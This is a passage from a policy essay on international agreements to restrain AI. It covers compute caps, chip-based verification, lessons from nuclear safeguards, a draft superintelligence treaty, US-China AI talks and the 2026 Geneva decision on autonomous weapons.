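The first step is the easiest to question, because states sometimes accept rules that nobody checks, as Wan and colleagues found. But unverified rules have worked best where states had little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining a ban that had no inspectors, and an army that is losing drones to jamming would be at least as tempted to cheat.

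The argument is weaker for general models, because a treaty could limit how they are made instead of how people use them. Vaynman and Volpe did not study semiconductors, so their evidence includes no attempt to restrain a technology by controlling its chips.

### Limiting computing power instead

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A treaty could cap the FLOP anyone may use to train one model, whether it is for an army or a bank. Inspectors would then measure computation rather than judge what the model is for. The Montreal Protocol worked in much the same way, since customs officers who find CFCs rarely have to ask about their intended use. But the cap would also restrict civilian work, so states would avoid the problem of distinguishability by giving up more benefits.

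Computing power is easier to control than software because it requires physical equipment that few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, whereas many more countries can mine uranium. Governments have also set clear thresholds for computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

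How easily others could detect a violation depends on where the cap is. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore need about 320,000 of these chips for 90 days. They would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as 375,000 American homes. Satellite images could reveal a site of that size, but not whether it was being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 320 chips and as much power as 375 homes, so it would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Either run would take less space and power with newer chips.

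Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is working on, so that inspectors could find out what the chips are doing. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their snapshots, and check that they match a run that the developer has declared and the rules allow.

Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a forbidden run uses a share *f* of a country's chips and inspectors sample *n* of the country's chips, the chance of finding at least one used in the run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a run that uses 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance, however many chips the country has. But the calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the snapshots and that the inspectors know about all the chips.

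American export controls give some idea of how hard it is to keep track of chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is more than 400 times the number of chips needed for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty could do better, because China would have agreed to help count the chips on its territory, whereas it has no reason to enforce American export rules. But if China decided to cheat, inspectors would again be looking for chips that a government wanted to hide.

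### What the nuclear record suggests

Nuclear safeguards face a similar task, since they also keep count of dual-use material. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined the checks on compliance with three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system that states have widely adopted has had no known major failure, and it caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did worse, including the older nuclear safeguards, which focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones.

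This record is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well inspections work. Nobody can count violations that remain secret, and states choose whether to accept the strongest inspections, so those with the most to hide can refuse them. Detection also does not guarantee compliance. The United States found that Russia had developed a missile the INF Treaty banned, and the treaty ended anyway.

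Baker expects three main obstacles to similar checks on AI chips and argues that preparation could reduce each to a level that governments have managed before.

| Obstacle | What states accepted for nuclear technology | Preparation needed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of spying and sabotage | The superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were | A secure way to inspect chips without revealing the data and software on them |
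| Cost | Regular measurements and surveillance at nuclear plants | Affordable checks, and rules that cover only large-scale computing |
| Lack of precedents and legal powers | Inspections that began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities | A limited system that governments can expand quickly |

The conclusion applies only to training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and only if ordinary chips can't be used to get round the rules. Baker also thought in 2023 that states would tolerate less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a fairly low priority.

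Chinese and Western researchers have begun some of the preparation on paper. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, considers how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each country could check. It treats verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary. It also considers how to research verification tools that both countries would trust, which resembles Vaynman's earlier suggestion that rivals build inspection equipment together. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Their paper commits neither government to anything, but it gives officials in both countries a common starting point.

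### A draft treaty and its weak point

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty that shows what a strict cap on training compute would involve. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a facility open to monitoring. Smaller clusters pose little risk because even 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the cap. People could keep using existing AI applications.

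The cap is very low. Researchers estimate that OpenAI used 20 times as much computing power, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One reason for setting the cap so low is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after four years, a training run at the cap would produce a model as good as one that had needed 64 times as much computing power, or 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, when the treaty began.

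Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This brings back the problem the cap was supposed to avoid, because a better training method can start as an idea on a whiteboard, and similar mathematics may be useful for harmless products. Inspectors enforcing the ban would have to examine the work of engineers who have many legitimate secrets. The draft relies partly on legal prohibitions and whistleblowers, which are likely to work better in open countries than closed ones. Without the research ban, though, the cap would gradually stop restraining anything unless governments kept lowering it.

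Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials and have one main use. People can copy software at almost no cost and use it for nearly anything. Horowitz and Kahn prefer rules for particular uses, such as medicine, transport or the military.

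They are right about how people use AI and that nobody could recall a model once its developer has published it. But these points do less to weaken Baker's comparison, which concerns only very large-scale training. Such training also depends on scarce equipment, at least for now. A more worrying difference is that 10²⁴ FLOP can train a more capable model every year. The computation needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months, while the IAEA has never had to deal with a similar fall in the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

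In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restraint would be harmful as well as hard to achieve. As training becomes cheaper, keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands requires controlling more and more people. It also leaves the technology with a few companies or governments, whose mistakes would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them. This makes sense for cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI too. It would offer less protection if a model helped someone release a new disease, since vaccines take time to make and distribute.

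Whether restraining AI is worth the cost depends on how much it would reduce the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure. Suppose delaying more capable models by a year would cost the world $1 trillion in lost benefits, and a disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, or several years of the world's output. The delay is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Two people who agree on everything else will therefore disagree about a treaty if one expects a reduction of 2 points and the other expects 0.01. American officials could use models of ozone loss and skin cancer to compare the costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol, but no comparable models exist for an AI disaster.

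### What developing states have asked for

Many developing states want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which they are more likely to face than to own. Brazil, Mexico and Panama, along with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations at the UN weapons conference in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Pakistan told the conference its decision would make or break the credibility of the convention under which it met. India has been more reluctant. It voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has argued that a binding treaty would be premature. As with landmines, a government's expectations of its neighbours seem to matter more than its income.

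On general models, developing states have mostly asked for help to take part. In July 2024, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese-led resolution in the UN General Assembly that called for training, technology and other support to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Developing states also want a say in how AI is governed. A UN advisory body found that year that 118 countries, most of them developing, belonged to none of seven major international efforts to govern AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual dialogue open to all governments, both limited to non-military AI. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power.

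A cap on AI training could raise each of the complaints made about earlier treaties. If it let American and Chinese companies keep models that nobody else could match, it would divide countries into those allowed the technology and those denied it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear weapons. A cap that applied equally to everyone would still protect the lead of the countries that trained large models first.

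Side payments may be easier to arrange for AI than for nuclear power, where supplying reactors also means training people who could build a bomb. A country that uses a finished model over the internet learns little about how to train one, so richer states could offer access without spreading the technology they want to restrain. But the provider can switch the service off, so governments that remember the nuclear exporters' restrictions would probably also ask for their own chips, which would need inspecting.

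### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have accepted no binding limits on it. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

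Official statements from the White House and China's State Council also provide for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). The next exchange is due in November. The American statement uses "SI", for "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The term therefore does not mean that the talks are about machines more intelligent than people.

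An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not require anyone to give up anything. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed their first nuclear test ban that August. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis the year before probably led to both, so their timing does not show that a hotline leads to a treaty. For AI, a channel may be more useful as the kind of small beginning that Baker recommends.

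Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, saying that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

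The Shenzhen understanding could matter if the two armed forces turn it into instructions, but as Bessent described it, it requires very little. He did not define "major", and an officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds would still count as "involved". Few generals want a machine to start a war on its own, so this is what Downs and colleagues call shallow cooperation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

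Each government has given the other reason to doubt it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts as saying that the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations. The US government has also reversed its domestic AI policy once, and a later president could reverse it again.

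China gives up little by calling for cooperation while its companies are behind, just as Russia gave up little by calling for arms limits in 1899. In 2022 China said it would support banning autonomous weapons that are lethal, wholly free of human control, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. It described these as features of a single unacceptable class, and hardly any army would want a weapon with all five. In February 2026 neither country joined the 35 that endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

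The chip restrictions may also make a later treaty harder to verify. Nvidia can still sell H200 chips to China with a licence, but Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own supply chain. He said that China is probably many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will have to watch a second supply chain, much of it inside China, and foreign suppliers will have lost most of their leverage.

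### The decision on autonomous weapons in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. States banned blinding lasers under the same convention. It has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start in 2026.

The wording weakened during the week. According to Løvold, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On the last night, supporters of a treaty accepted an "instrument" that could contain both binding and non-binding parts instead of a binding protocol. Russia still objected, and around 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a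 reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press also describes the result as a softened agreement without a commitment to binding rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN called the decision a "significant achievement". It gives diplomats a text to work on and a date. But the states that most want to build these weapons can veto any wording, and the United States has moved closer to Russia's position. In December 2024 it was among 166 countries that voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed, but in November 2025 it voted against a similar one.

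Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention, as the campaigners against landmines did. They would probably finish sooner and get stronger rules. The ICRC has already suggested banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people, and limiting the rest. The main military powers would probably stay out, as they did with the landmine and nuclear bans. Such a treaty could still discourage some exports and give later negotiators something to build on, but it would probably not stop an army at war from using a drone that can survive jamming.

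### Which scores could change

Experts disagree most about detectability for general models. Part of the disagreement arises because Vaynman and Volpe worry about recognising military uses, while Baker writes about measuring large training runs. The rest is over how long computing power will remain a good guide to what a model can do. If developers keep needing less of it, or get more of a model's ability from computing done while it answers questions, a cap on training will miss more of the capabilities that matter. The United States and China could try out inspections at one data centre in each country to learn whether inspectors can check chips without reading what is on them. The trial would not show whether inspectors can find chips that a government has hidden.

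The score for visible harm could change fastest, since one disaster that investigators traced to AI would change it within days. The Antarctic ozone hole and the Cuban missile crisis both made governments more willing to negotiate. A disaster involving autonomous weapons might have a different effect, because an attack that horrified the public could also show other armies how well the weapons work.

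The political mood could change much faster than governments could arrange inspections for AI. No international body inspects AI data centres, whereas the IAEA had been inspecting nuclear plants for decades when the Gulf War exposed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, so governments could give it stronger powers.
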